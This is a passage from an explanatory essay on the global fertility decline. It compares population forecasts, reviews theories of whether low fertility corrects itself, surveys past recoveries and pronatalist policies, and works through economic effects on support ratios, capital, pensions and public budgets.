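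Some of the error comes from the UN's estimates of current fertility. The Honest Broker's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think* (2025) quotes Fernández-Villaverde's figure of 1.06 for Colombia's fertility rate, whereas the UN's 2024 edition has about 1.6. A forecast that starts half a child per woman too high will be wrong from its first year, even if it correctly predicts how fertility changes afterwards.

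The UN has mostly revised its population projections downward in recent years. Its 2024 edition put the probability of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Over the same decade, its projection for 2100 fell by 700 million people, or 6 per cent. Population Connection notes that the 2022 edition projected a slightly higher and later peak than the 2024 edition, of 10.4 billion in 2086. The UN attributes the earlier peak partly to lower fertility in some of the largest countries, especially China. It says nearly a fifth of all countries and areas have "ultra-low" fertility, below 1.4 births per woman.

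IHME models the causes of fertility instead of extrapolating from past fertility, but it also overestimated China's population. Its 2020 forecast had the population peaking at 1.43 billion in 2024 and falling to 732 million by 2100. The decline actually began in 2022, from about 1.41 billion, and the UN now projects 633 million for 2100.

### "Terra Incognita"

In a paper circulated in August 2026, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project that world population will peak at roughly 9 billion around 2056, "unless trends change". That is about thirty years before the UN's projected peak. In *The Luxury of Children* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde puts the peak in 2055 and dates the fall in fertility below replacement to 2025, a year earlier than the paper does.

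The two economists fit what statisticians call a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries and areas since 1950. In outline, it splits each country's fertility into two parts:

fertility = country's sensitivity × worldwide component + country's own part

The worldwide component is one series that all countries share, although some respond to it more strongly than others. It peaked in 1978 and has declined since. The blog Marginal Revolution suggests that the spread of birth control, with lags, may explain this. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that today's fertility decline comes from the country-specific trends. Of these, 219 are negative and none is levelling off.

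This directly challenges the UN's curves, in which the decline slows as fertility nears two and then gives way to a recovery. But the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. A tally of 236 gives a Pacific island the same weight as India, and in many poor countries the series back to 1950 consists largely of estimates. A trend that has not levelled off so far could also still do so in 2035.

The 2056 date would also require larger forecast errors than those seen so far. The UN's medium projection puts the world's population at about 9.8 billion in the mid-2050s. A population of 9 billion, with the same number of deaths, would require about 27 million fewer births a year on average over the next thirty years, or about a fifth fewer than the UN projects. That is more than twice the shortfall in the 37 countries. The result would be close to the UN's low scenario, in which women eventually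 have half a child fewer than in the medium one. This is plausible, but only if fertility keeps falling where it is still high.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations, such as income, housing costs or women's education, fits a decline that is concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women. They speculate that the cause is modernity. In a society built around large organisations and formal qualifications, a third child is expensive and people lose little by having none. They also suggest that women's position outside the home has changed more than men's role inside it. Modernity has no agreed measure, so it would be hard to include in a forecasting model.

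They also argue that because children come in whole numbers, it takes very little to move a cohort from 1.8 to 1.3. Here are two hypothetical groups of 100 women:

| | No children | One | Two | Three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cohort | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Later cohort | 25 | 30 | 35 | 10 | 1.3 |

The later cohort's fertility is well into the range that the UN calls ultra-low, even though no woman needs to change her plans by more than one child and half the women need not change theirs at all.

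In the education example above, extra schooling cut fertility from 4.2 to 3.05 because the gaps between groups stayed the same. But if the decline really is fastest among less educated women, those gaps will narrow. Suppose fertility also falls to 3.5 among women with no schooling and to 3.0 among those who finished primary school, which brings the national rate to 2.65. A model with fixed gaps would then forecast too many births and attribute too much of the decline to schooling.

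### Why the UN expects some recovery

The UN's case rests mainly on several countries where low fertility rose again, and the later phase of its model draws on their experience. Sweden's fertility rate rose from 1.5 in 1999 to nearly 2.0 in 2010, but by 2024 it had dropped to about 1.4. In the version of the method published in 2011, the evidence on recovery also came only from countries that had recovered, because a country entered the later phase only after its fertility had risen from below two children for two five-year periods in a row.

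A better reason is that total fertility rates should recover a little once women stop postponing births. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick accept this, but their best guess is that the rebound will be small. They expect fertility to stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, with only very religious societies staying at 1.8. Their figure for northern Europe is above the UN's average of 1.4 for countries past their peak, so they disagree with the UN mainly about East Asia and Latin America.

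The United Nations also lists policies that can encourage people to have children, including paid parental leave, affordable childcare and a more equal division of work at home. Results so far are mixed. Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood support in its 2026 financial year. Aris reports that Singapore's fertility rate fell from 0.97 in 2024 to a record low of 0.87 in 2025, though nobody knows how low it would have been without government support. South Korea's rate has risen for two years running, to around 0.8. Couples who put off marriage and children during the pandemic could account for the whole rise, and the rate is still far below 1.4.

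## Whether low fertility corrects itself

Low fertility would correct itself if a shrinking population changed people's lives in ways that led them to have more children. The main forecasters all set this feedback to zero. Researchers have proposed several feedbacks, some that would raise births and others that would lower them further.

### Income and the cost of children

The oldest theory comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that people have more children when they are better off. Land limits how much food a country can produce, so a growing population has less food per person, and eventually births fall or deaths rise until growth stops. When a population shrinks, each person has more land, so incomes and births rise.

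This kind of feedback can stop a decline completely because it depends on population size, which keeps falling until fertility is back at replacement. Suppose the fertility rate is 1.6 and every halving of the population raises it by 0.25. After two halvings, fertility reaches 2.1 and the population settles at a quarter of its original size. A weaker effect would also stop the decline, but at a smaller population.

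Industrialisation reversed the link between income and births. Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2023), in *Fertility in High-Income Countries*, report that the total fertility rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 3.29 in 1960 to 1.63 in 2019.

Economists explain the reversal partly by the value of parents' time. In a simple version, a couple spends a fixed share of their potential earnings on children, and the cost of a child is the pay that the mother gives up:

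children = [share of earnings spent on children × (his pay + her pay)] ÷ [share of her working time each child takes × her pay]

Suppose a couple spends 20 per cent of its potential income on children, and each child takes 20 per cent of the mother's working time. The couple then has 1 + (his pay ÷ her pay) children. If he could earn 30,000 a year and she could earn 10,000, they have four. If his pay rises to 40,000, they have five, as Malthus would expect. If her pay rises to 30,000 instead, they have two, because each child now costs three times as much in lost earnings. Bloom and colleagues find ample evidence that men's earnings raise fertility where women do most of the childcare. Higher earnings for women also make a family richer, but the higher cost of their time can outweigh this.

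The American economist Gary Becker added another explanation in 1960, that parents choose how much to spend on each child as well as how many to have. A couple with 60,000 to spend on children can raise four at 15,000 each. If they also want to spend 15,000 per child on schooling, they can afford only two. Oded Galor and David Weil built this choice into a theory of economic growth in 2000. In their account, new technology makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer and better-educated children, who then produce more new technology.

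*A Cohort Perspective on Latin America's Fertility Transition* offers some support for these theories. It uses censuses from 17 countries to follow women born between the 1920s and the 1970s. The paper finds that births fell one-for-one with child deaths, which by itself would leave the number of surviving children unchanged. The number of surviving children fell where women had more education or more of them had jobs.

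Under these theories, it is hard to say how a labour shortage would affect births. If a smaller workforce pushes up everyone's pay, parents have more to spend, but they lose more income for each hour they spend on childcare, and schooling may bring a higher return. In the simple formula, raising both partners' pay by the same percentage does not change the number of births.

### Fertility in the most developed countries

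Fertility might recover once a country is rich enough. According to Bloom and colleagues, fertility has begun to rise with income again in some countries. They point to public childcare and parental leave, fathers who do more at home, flexible jobs, and wider acceptance of working mothers. Well-paid parents can also buy childcare. If the couple who each earn 30,000 can pay 4,000 a year for childcare instead of losing 6,000 of the mother's pay for each child, the formula gives three children instead of two. Higher pay then raises the number of children, as long as childcare doesn't become more expensive too.

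In 2009 the demographer Mikko Myrskylä and two colleagues compared countries' fertility with their scores on the Human Development Index, which the United Nations calculates from income, education and health. They reported that fertility fell as the index rose, but increased again at the highest levels. Other researchers found this increase only where men and women were fairly equal.

Newer data have undermined the claim. Myrskylä's own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2025), reported that fertility in American states rose at advanced stages of development before 2010 but has since fallen in every state, whatever its level of development. In a *Nature Human Behaviour* commentary summarised by IIASA, Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois conclude that the available data don't support a rebound.

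The most direct re-test is by Spears and five co-authors, three of them at the UN Development Programme, which publishes the index. Their abstract is in the programme for the American Economic Association's *Low Fertility* session, due in January 2027. They find that a simple curve with no upturn predicts countries' fertility well from the index, and that fertility doesn't rebound at the highest levels of the UN's measures of gender equality either. They say this challenges the recovery that major population projections assume. The re-test covers only levels of development that some country has already reached, and it compares national averages, so cheap childcare or more help from fathers could still raise births in a particular country.

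### Smaller generations

The American economist Richard Easterlin proposed in the 1960s that births move in cycles. People born in a large generation compete for jobs, earn less, marry later and have fewer children. Their children then belong to a small generation, find good jobs easily and have larger families. Bloom and colleagues think this helps explain the baby boom that followed the Second World War, but not the long decline since. Under this theory, the small generations born after the boom should have had more children than their parents' generation did, but in most rich countries they have had fewer.

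Bloom and colleagues cite recent studies in which higher house prices increase births among homeowners, who become wealthier, and reduce them among renters. If a shrinking population made houses cheaper, renters might have more children, but owners might have fewer. The net effect would depend on how many young couples rent.

Support in old age is also a reason to have children, and economists think that public pensions weakened it. If ageing countries cut pensions sharply, this reason might matter again, but no rich country has cut them enough to test that.

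### Inherited family size

People from large families tend to have more children. Some biologists and economists have concluded that low fertility can't last, because the descendants of large families will make up a growing share of each generation. The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page made this argument in 2019.

Suppose that half of women have one child and half have three, so the average is two. Three-quarters of the children then come from families of three, so the average child's mother has 2.5 children. If daughters copied their mothers exactly, the next generation would average 2.5 children each. If they inherited only a fifth of the difference, the average would rise from 2.0 to 2.1. A gain of 0.1 per generation would matter over several centuries, but fertility in the OECD countries fell by more than 1.6 children per woman in the two generations after 1960. Arenberg, Kuruc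 and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that in Collins and Page's model, once a country has completed its demographic transition, average fertility can only rise, whereas in developed countries it has been falling for half a century.

Their main argument is that a high-fertility group can lose members faster than it adds them. If daughters of small families never switch to having large ones, then

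growth of the large-family group per generation = daughters per woman × share of daughters who also have large families

The group shrinks if the result is below one, and the whole population eventually shrinks with it.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 women, 100 belong to the large-family group. Women in that group average 1.5 daughters who grow up (about three children in all), and the other women average 0.7 (about one and a half children). The two cases differ only in how many daughters of large families go on to have large families.

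| Generation | 80% stay: large-family women | 80% stay: all women | 60% stay: large-family women | 60% stay: all women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 144 | 642 | 81 | 618 |
| 4 | 207 | 533 | 66 | 407 |
| 6 | 299 | 577 | 53 | 283 |
| 8 | 430 | 736 | 43 | 207 |
| 10 | 619 | 1,014 | 35 | 156 |

If 80 per cent of those born into the group stay, it grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation (1.5 × 0.8). The population falls for about four generations, then grows back to its starting size by the tenth, after roughly 300 years. If 60 per cent stay, the factor is 0.9 and the population keeps declining. The share of women with large families still rises from 10 per cent to about 25 per cent in the long run, which raises average fertility, but not to replacement. The group must keep two-thirds of those born into it to maintain its size, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

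Arenberg and colleagues also let people switch in both directions. If H and L are the numbers of daughters per woman in the large-family and small-family groups, and p and q are the shares of daughters in each group who follow their mothers, the population can't grow in the long run if

p × H < [1 − H × L + q × L × (H − 1)] ÷ (1 − L)

In their example, women in one group have an average of 1.2 daughters and women in the other have 0.33, and 80 per cent and 75 per cent of those daughters, respectively, stay in their mothers' group. The left side is 0.96 and the right side is 0.975, so the population declines even though fertility runs strongly in families. But it shrinks by only about 1.3 per cent per generation and would take some 1,500 years to halve. If 82 per cent of daughters in the high-fertility group stayed, instead of 80 per cent, the population would grow.

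Their evidence about real groups is stronger than this example. They used surveys from 48 mostly developing countries that account for 60 per cent of the world's births, and counted how many children women had by age 30. The number fell from older to younger cohorts in all but two countries. It also fell in all 16 groups they defined in India by region, religion, schooling, and town or countryside. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but the number fell by about a fifth for both groups between the cohorts born in the 1940s and the 1970s. The share of Americans who report being religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019. So high-fertility groups have been having fewer children, and at least some of them have been losing members.

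### Imitation and the low-fertility trap

Feedback can also push births further down. In 2006 Lutz, Vegard Skirbekk and Maria Rita Testa proposed the low-fertility trap hypothesis, which describes three ways this could happen. Low fertility leaves fewer women to have children a generation later. Young people who grow up among small families come to want small families. And young people whose incomes fall short of the living standards they grew up with put off having children.

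A trap is possible if people's wishes respond sharply to what they see within a certain range. Suppose people choose their family size according to the average around them, as in this invented example:

| Average family size people see | Average family size they then have |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 |

If a recession pushes fertility from 2.0 down to 1.8, the next generation has 1.9 children and fertility climbs back to 2.0. If the recession pushes it down to 1.4, the next generation has 1.3, and fertility settles at 1.2 even after the economy recovers. A government could reverse this by raising fertility above 1.6 for a generation, after which it would keep rising by itself.

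Galiani and Sosa (2026), in *The Empathy Channel in Fertility*, propose a milder mechanism, in which being around babies makes adults want babies, so a fall in births weakens the next generation's desire for children. They cite brain scans in which pictures of infants' faces activate the reward system of women who have never given birth, and surveys in which feelings about babies predict "baby fever" better than weighing costs and benefits.

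Their model adds a term to parents' preferences whose strength depends on

empathy signal = 1 − e^(−exposure)

where exposure is the average number of children per woman in a person's surroundings. The signal rises steeply at first and then levels off. When exposure falls from 2.4 to 2.0, the signal drops by 0.045. When it falls from 1.4 to 1.0, the signal drops by 0.12. The feedback therefore hardly matters when families are large and gets stronger as they shrink.

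They then simulate a 17 per cent rise in the cost of raising children in close-knit communities and a 23 per cent rise elsewhere. Average fertility falls from 2.48 to 1.98. Without the empathy term it would have fallen to 2.04, so empathy accounts for 13.4 per cent of the decline.

That figure comes from the simulation and is not a measured share of the fall in rich countries. Galiani and Sosa chose the strength of the empathy term, and when they varied it, the share ranged from 3 to 33 per cent. They chose the starting fertility rates to represent a stylised population, with American survey data as a guide.

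In the model, the feedback makes the effect of a cost increase 10 to 12 per cent larger, which corresponds to f ≈ 0.1 in the formula D ÷ (1 − f). The feedback would be stronger at lower fertility. Applying the model's equations to the less close-knit group alone, with costs high enough that women have one child each, gives f ≈ 0.3. Something that directly prevented ten births would then prevent about 14 in total. The feedback would not keep fertility low permanently, because fertility can settle at only one level for a given cost of children. If that cost returned to its old level, fertility would too.

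There is fairly good evidence that people influence each other's decisions about having children, but it mostly concerns when they have them, not how many. Galiani and Sosa cite Norwegian records in which a sibling's birth more than doubles the chance that a childless person will have a first child soon afterwards, and an American study in which the effect of a friend's birth peaks after about two years. Someone who has a baby at 28 instead of 31 because her sister just had one may end up with the same number of children as she would have otherwise. It is also hard to separate influence from the similar incomes and beliefs that siblings and friends tend to have.

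A change in what people want from life could have the same effect as imitation. Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026), in *Falling Fertility*, find that fewer people now believe that women or men need children to lead a fulfilled life. Of all the attitudes they studied, this belief changed most over a decade, and its decline contributed most to the fall in the number of children people intend to have, especially among less-educated women. If people who grow up among childless adults are less likely to hold this belief, low fertility would reinforce itself. But the belief could also be declining for unrelated reasons.

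*Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) notes that fertility has dropped further in many countries that were already below replacement a decade ago. Either a low-fertility trap or a common cause that is still getting stronger would produce this pattern.

### Past recoveries

In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) examine what happened to cohort birth rates after they fell, without addressing the mechanism. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) quotes their main result that the cohort rate has fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries, and no later cohort in any of them has reached 2.1.

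The general trend is also downward. In 17 of 19 countries with suitable records, the most recent cohort to finish having children had fewer than the cohort born twenty years earlier. The exceptions are Denmark, where the average rose slightly from 1.88 to 1.91, and the United States, where women born in 1958 had 1.99 children on average and women born in 1978 had 2.20. The American rise doesn't seem to be lasting. The Center for Retirement Research (2026) finds that younger American cohorts have fallen further and further behind earlier ones at the same age, so far that they are unlikely to catch up.

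According to Sex, Drugs and Economics, Geruso and Spears attribute 37 per cent of the fall in cohort rates between women born in 1956 and those born in 1976 to childlessness, and the rest to parents having fewer children. This limits how much a decline in childlessness could raise the rate. Of Japanese women born in 1979, 27 per cent had no children and the mothers had 2.03 on average, so the cohort rate was 1.48. If all of them had become mothers with the same average number of children, the rate would still have been just under replacement.

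The baby boom is the main historical example of a recovery. Van Bavel (2008), in *Subreplacement Fertility in the West before the Baby Boom (1900-1940)*, finds that fertility was below replacement in many Western countries for ten to twenty years between the world wars. In Britain it fell to 1.79 in 1935, according to Works in Progress' *Understanding the Baby Boom* (2023), and more than half of Europeans lived in countries below replacement by the 1920s. Fertility then rose in much of the West. Guldi and Hershbein report that the total fertility rate in the United States rose by 60 per cent between 1940 and 1960 and cohort rates rose by 45 per cent, so the boom was much more than a change in the timing of births.

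A 45 per cent rise would lift a cohort rate of 1.5 to about 2.2, which is above replacement, but a rate of 1.0 only to 1.45. The American boom shows that lifetime births can rise substantially within a few decades, even in a rich country where most people can limit their families. But it was temporary, and there has not been another on that scale since.

### What policy has changed

Geruso and Spears conclude that policies to raise births can greatly change annual fertility rates without much changing how many children women have over their lives. Their best-known example is Romania, where the communist government severely restricted abortion and contraception under Decree 770 of 1966. The extract in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026) compares Romania with neighbouring Bulgaria, also communist. Romania's total fertility rate nearly doubled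 within a year, then fell quickly as people adapted. A woman who had an unplanned baby in 1968 could still avoid a later one. Romania's cohort rate, the average number of children women had over their lives, showed no large, sustained rise relative to Bulgaria's while the decree was in force.

The demographer Lyman Stone, who supports paying people to have children, disputes this. Stone (2026), in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil*, compares Romania with the average of several neighbours and measures how many of their fertile years each cohort of women spent under the decree. The cohorts with the most exposure had the highest fertility among these countries, and fertility fell in later cohorts as exposure fell. He also thinks money mattered. Between 1966 and 1970, the birth rate for fifth children rose by 53 per cent, although women with four children could still get legal abortions.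 But contraceptives had also become harder for these women to buy, so the increase isn't clear evidence that money raised fertility.

Stone accepts, as the other side does, that fertility fell sharply after the regime collapsed in 1989, and says that such policies work only while they last. A girl of 15 in 1967 was 37 in 1989, so only a few cohorts spent most of their fertile years under the decree. Comparing these women with those in one neighbouring country can easily give a different answer from comparing them with an average of several countries. The decree also did terrible harm. Many women died after illegal abortions, the police took women for forced pregnancy checks, and the number of children in state care rose.

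Hungary has relied on financial incentives instead. Its total fertility rate rose during the 2010s, but researchers quoted by the AEI found that this was largely because the shift to later parenthood slowed. The AEI adds that births might have been even lower without the policies.

Even a small rise in births would greatly affect population size over centuries if it lasted. If a policy raised a constant fertility rate from 1.5 to 1.75 births per woman, the population after ten generations would be 16 per cent of its starting size instead of 3.5 per cent.

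Cheaper education might raise lifetime births. Another paper in the American Economic Association session models South Korea, where parents in Seoul spend 8.2 per cent of household income on private education for each child. In the model, cutting education costs nationwide by 5 per cent of income per child raises lifetime births by 7 per cent. Adding payments to parents, funded by a 5 per cent tax on people without children, brings the increase to 9 per cent. Spending the money only in Seoul can lower national births, because it draws families into a city where people have fewer children.

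Governments have been much better at lowering fertility than at raising it. Sex, Drugs and Economics describes research on China's 1970s campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, which came before the one-child policy. By comparing provinces that started the campaign at different times, the researchers estimate that it cut the total fertility rate by almost one child per woman, mostly because women had fewer children over their lifetimes. The government imposed severe penalties, and fertility was already falling when the campaign began.

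### What the record can show about later centuries

Geruso and Spears think low fertility is likely to persist, though they accept that future birth rates are uncertain. Their evidence is good for the next few decades but much weaker for later centuries. In most of the 24 countries, cohort rates fell below 1.9 only among women born since about 1950, so the record covers roughly one generation per country.

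Even if none of 24 low-fertility countries has returned to replacement, eventual recoveries remain possible. If each country had an independent 5 per cent chance of returning to replacement in each generation, there would be about a 29 per cent chance of seeing no recoveries among 24 countries in one generation. Yet over ten generations, about 40 per cent of the countries would be expected to recover at least once. In practice, countries share causes such as new technology and changing attitudes, so the 24 cases count for fewer than 24 independent tests, and a future change could affect many countries at once.

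Spears and colleagues found that the eventual size of the population also depends heavily on when any recovery in fertility begins. The record of the past fifty years does not indicate whether that would be in 2100 or 2400.

The effects of inheritance have had little time to appear either. In the table of large and small families, the two populations are almost the same size after two generations and differ sixfold after ten. Small groups could eventually matter most if their fertility stays high and their children remain members. Galiani and Sosa point to the Amish, a Christian community in North America that has kept high fertility despite access to modern contraception. A community in which women have six children needs to keep only about 35 per cent of them to maintain its size. A group of one million people that doubled every generation would pass 8 billion in 13 generations, or about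 390 years. This calculation assumes that the group's behaviour stays constant for four centuries, and a projection of endless decline makes the same assumption about everyone else.

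## What an older population does to living standards, public budgets and care

Lower fertility first reduces the dependency ratio and later raises it. Even if nothing else about the economy changes, this makes living standards higher at first and lower later than they would otherwise have been.

### Fewer children, then fewer workers

The support ratio compares the number of workers with the number of people they support. Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, uses a version that allows for different needs at different ages:

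support ratio = working-age people ÷ (0.72 × young + working-age people + 1.27 × old)

The weights come from the economist David Cutler and colleagues, who calculated in 1990 that a person under 20 needs 0.72 times as much consumption as a working-age adult, including schooling, and a person over 65 needs 1.27 times as much, including medical care. If output per worker stays the same, consumption per person rises and falls in proportion to the ratio.

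The hypothetical population of 600 people in the opening section shows how the effect of low fertility changes over time. The table compares that population's consumption per person at a fertility rate of 1.4 with its consumption per person at 2.0, which is replacement level in that example.

| | If all ages have equal needs | With Cutler's weights |
|---|---|---|
| After 25 years | 12% higher | 9% higher |
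| After 50 years | 8% lower | 12% lower |
| Long run | the same | 4% lower |

In the long run, the low-fertility population shrinks by a fifth every 25 years, yet consumption per person is almost the same as at replacement fertility. This population has more old people to support but fewer children. The gains and losses during the transition are much larger than the permanent effect.

Weil finds the same pattern in South Korea. Between 1975 and 2000, the working-age share of the population rose from 46 to 64 per cent, which added 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of output per person. Between 2020 and 2050, ageing will subtract about 1.1 points a year. The support ratio in 2050 will be 27.5 per cent lower than in 2020 if people of all ages have equal needs, and 32.5 per cent lower with Cutler's weights.

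To find the permanent effect, Weil compares populations whose birth and death rates have been constant long enough for their age structure to settle. Consumption per person is 7.5 per cent lower in a population that shrinks by 2 per cent a year than in one of constant size, or 14.5 per cent lower with Cutler's weights. A decline that fast corresponds to one child per woman, with mothers aged 35 on average. Korea's loss by 2050 is more than twice as large because it is measured from 2020, an unusually good year near the end of the country's demographic dividend.

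Koreans can still become richer. If output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year, output per person will be 31 per cent higher in 2050 than in 2020, compared with 81 per cent higher if the support ratio had not changed.

### More capital for each worker

The support ratio leaves out capital: the buildings, machines and roads that people work with. The standard way to include it is the growth model that the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956. People save a fixed share of output and invest it. Some of that investment replaces capital that wears out, some equips additional workers, and some keeps up with rising productivity. In the long run

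capital ÷ output = saving rate ÷ (workforce growth + productivity growth + depreciation)

and, if capital earns a third of output, output per worker is proportional to the square root of this ratio.

Suppose that productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and workforce growth falls from 1 per cent to −0.5 per cent. The sum of these three rates falls from 8 per cent to 6.5 per cent. Output per worker eventually becomes √(8 ÷ 6.5) times what it would otherwise have been, a gain of about 11 per cent. With a saving rate of 24 per cent, capital rises from 3.0 to 3.7 years' worth of output. The economy closes about 4 per cent of the remaining gap each year, so half the gain arrives within 16 years.

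This benefit lasts, unlike the one from a one-off drop in the workforce, because a workforce that keeps shrinking never needs investment to equip newcomers. The gain is a one-time rise in output per worker, but total output grows permanently more slowly, by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3.

The saving rate may not stay fixed, since retired people tend to spend what they saved earlier. If ageing cut the rate from 24 to 19.5 per cent, the gain in output per worker would disappear. More capital per worker also lowers the return on capital. In the example, the return after depreciation falls from about 6 per cent to 4 per cent, which helps workers and borrowers but hurts people living on savings.

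A world simulation in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) also produces a glut of capital and very low returns. Its main comparison is between the UN's 2017 and 2024 population projections. Under the 2024 projection, world output in 2100 is 10 per cent lower, China's share of it is 14.9 rather than 25.6 per cent, and payroll taxes for old-age benefits are far higher. Living standards need not fall by as much as total output.

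If only one country ages, its savers can invest abroad, so its own workers benefit less from those savings. According to the US National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?*, capital stocks have risen after births fell, contrary to standard growth models, perhaps partly because firms invested in labour-saving technology.

### The combined effect in rich and poor countries

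Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, combines these effects for the United States. His measure is consumption per person, adjusted for age. He includes support for children and old people, the investment needed for a growing workforce, the sustainability of government debt, pressure on natural resources and the pace of technical progress.

Weil isolates the effect of low fertility with simulations, and with projections from the United Nations and the US Social Security Administration, in which only fertility varies. This matters because much of today's ageing comes from longer lives and the retirement of the baby boomers, and higher fertility now would prevent neither.

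He concludes that the impact of continued low fertility is "likely to be negative but small" and appears only after a long adjustment. A return to replacement fertility would lower the standard of living for several decades.

A rough calculation shows why it would take so long. The United States has about 340 million people and 3.6 million births a year. *Demographic Headwinds* (Kearney and Pardue, 2026) puts its 2024 fertility rate at 1.63, so a return to 2.1 would add about a million births a year. After 20 years there would be about 21 million more children but no additional workers, which would cut consumption per person by 4 to 6 per cent, depending on how much children need.

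The loss would end once workers made up as large a share of the extra people as of everyone else. Kearney and Pardue put that share at 58 per cent today. After 48 years, 28 of the 48 extra year groups would have reached working age, which is also 58 per cent. The extra people's own children would delay this, while ageing in the rest of the population would bring it forward.

Fewer births raise living standards for much longer in countries where fertility is high. *The Effect of Fertility Reduction on Economic Growth* (2013), by Quamrul Ashraf, David Weil and Joshua Wilde, simulates Nigeria under the UN's medium projection and its low one, in which women eventually have half a child fewer. Output per person is 5.6 per cent higher under the low projection after 20 years and 11.9 per cent higher after 50. Besides age structure and capital, the model includes schooling, the time parents spend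 on children, and the crowding of land and other natural resources.

Nigeria's gain is still growing at the point where the United States would start to lose from low fertility. A single fixed number for the effect of births on income would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two countries.

### Whether the best fertility rate is below replacement

Some demographers argue that material living standards are highest when fertility is below replacement. In the commentary where they reject a fertility rebound, Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois put the fertility rate that maximises material well-being in rich countries at "often around 1.5 or even lower", depending on the cost of capital and on how much each generation transfers to the others. Nater (2026) quotes the commentary at length in *Experts*, an article for the campaign group Population Connection.

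Their argument rests partly on capital, as in the Solow example, and partly on education. If parents and governments spend more on each child when there are fewer children, each worker in the smaller workforce will be more productive. People may also work more. Suppose the working-age population falls by 30 per cent, its employment rate rises from 70 to 77 per cent, and better education makes each worker 20 per cent more productive. The workforce, adjusted for productivity, is then only about 8 per cent smaller (0.7 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 0.92).

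In Marois and Lutz's projections for China, the dependency ratio is lower with a fertility rate of 0.8 than with 1.7 until around 2050, and higher afterwards. When they account for education and employment, the burden at a rate of 0.8 does not increase substantially up to 2070.

That result compares China in 2070 with China today, so it does not show that low fertility has no economic cost. Education and employment could also rise at a fertility rate of 1.7. Only the improvement caused by fewer births should count in their favour, and its size depends on how much more families would actually spend on each child. The comparison also ends in 2070, when the oldest people born in the 2020s will be only 50, so most of the cost of supporting these small generations in retirement comes later.

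Whether consumption per person is highest with a shrinking or a growing population can also depend on the needs of old people relative to children. In Weil's South Korean figures, it is highest when the population shrinks by about 0.25 per cent a year if all ages have equal needs, but when it grows by slightly less than 1 per cent a year under Cutler's weights, which give old people greater needs than children. Including physical capital lowers both growth rates by roughly half a percentage point in an economy closed to foreign investment. With 30 years between generations, the fertility rate that maximises consumption per person is then about 1.7 with equal needs and about 2.4 with Cutler's weights.

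Taxes raise the best rate further. Weil reports that public transfers pay for, on average, 74 per cent of old people's consumption in European countries, while families bear more of the cost of children. High taxes discourage some work, so a euro the state spends on a pensioner costs the economy more than a euro parents spend on their own child.

Geruso and Spears object that calculations about age structure and public finances leave out the benefits of a large population. A train network needs enough passengers to cover its fixed costs, and a smaller population may produce fewer new ideas. These losses would build up over a longer period than Marois and Lutz's projections cover. In IIASA's summary, Lutz says there is no single ideal fertility level that guarantees prosperity. He advises governments to adapt pensions and invest in education instead of trying to raise births.

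### Pensions and public budgets

Many public pension systems use the contributions of today's workers to pay today's pensioners. For such a system to balance,

tax rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

If the average pension is 40 per cent of the average wage and there are 30 pensioners per 100 workers, paying for pensions takes a 12 per cent tax on wages. With 45 pensioners per 100 workers, the tax must rise to 18 per cent, or pensions must fall to 27 per cent of wages. Raising the retirement age would reduce the number of pensioners per worker. If a projection keeps both the pension level and the retirement age fixed, only the tax rate can adjust.

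Weil cites an estimate that, if immigration stays constant, the eurozone will have 57 people over 65 for every 100 people aged 20 to 64 in 2050, up from 35 in 2019. Taxes would have to rise by five percentage points of GDP, to 46 per cent, to maintain support for the old. With five times as much immigration, they would have to rise by three points.

Fertility has a moderate effect on the finances of Social Security, the US public pension system, over 75 years and a large one at the end of that period. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, report that the programme's 75-year deficit is 18 per cent higher as a share of payroll if fertility stays on its current low path than under the official central assumption. Brown Political Review's *Un-Conceivable* says that in 2099 payroll taxes would have to be 59 per cent higher than today's 12.4 per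 cent of wages if fertility stays at 1.6, and 28 per cent higher if it is at replacement. The student magazine gives no source for these figures, but they are consistent with births having their full effect only after several decades. They also imply that taxes would have to rise substantially in either case.

Higher fertility would not help the US federal budget over the next thirty years. Dettling and Pardue (2026) compare continued low fertility with a return to replacement level in 2026. Deficits and debt stay on an unsustainable path through 2055 in both cases, and the outlook is somewhat worse with replacement fertility. The oldest of the extra children would be only 29 in 2055. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 98 per cent of GDP in 2024 to over 150 per cent in 2055, so taxes or spending will probably have to change before the extra workers can improve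 the budget.

Federal spending per person is about five times as high for older people as for children, according to EconoFact, a website where economists explain policy. State and local governments pay for most schooling, so a fall in births saves them money well before it reduces federal revenue.

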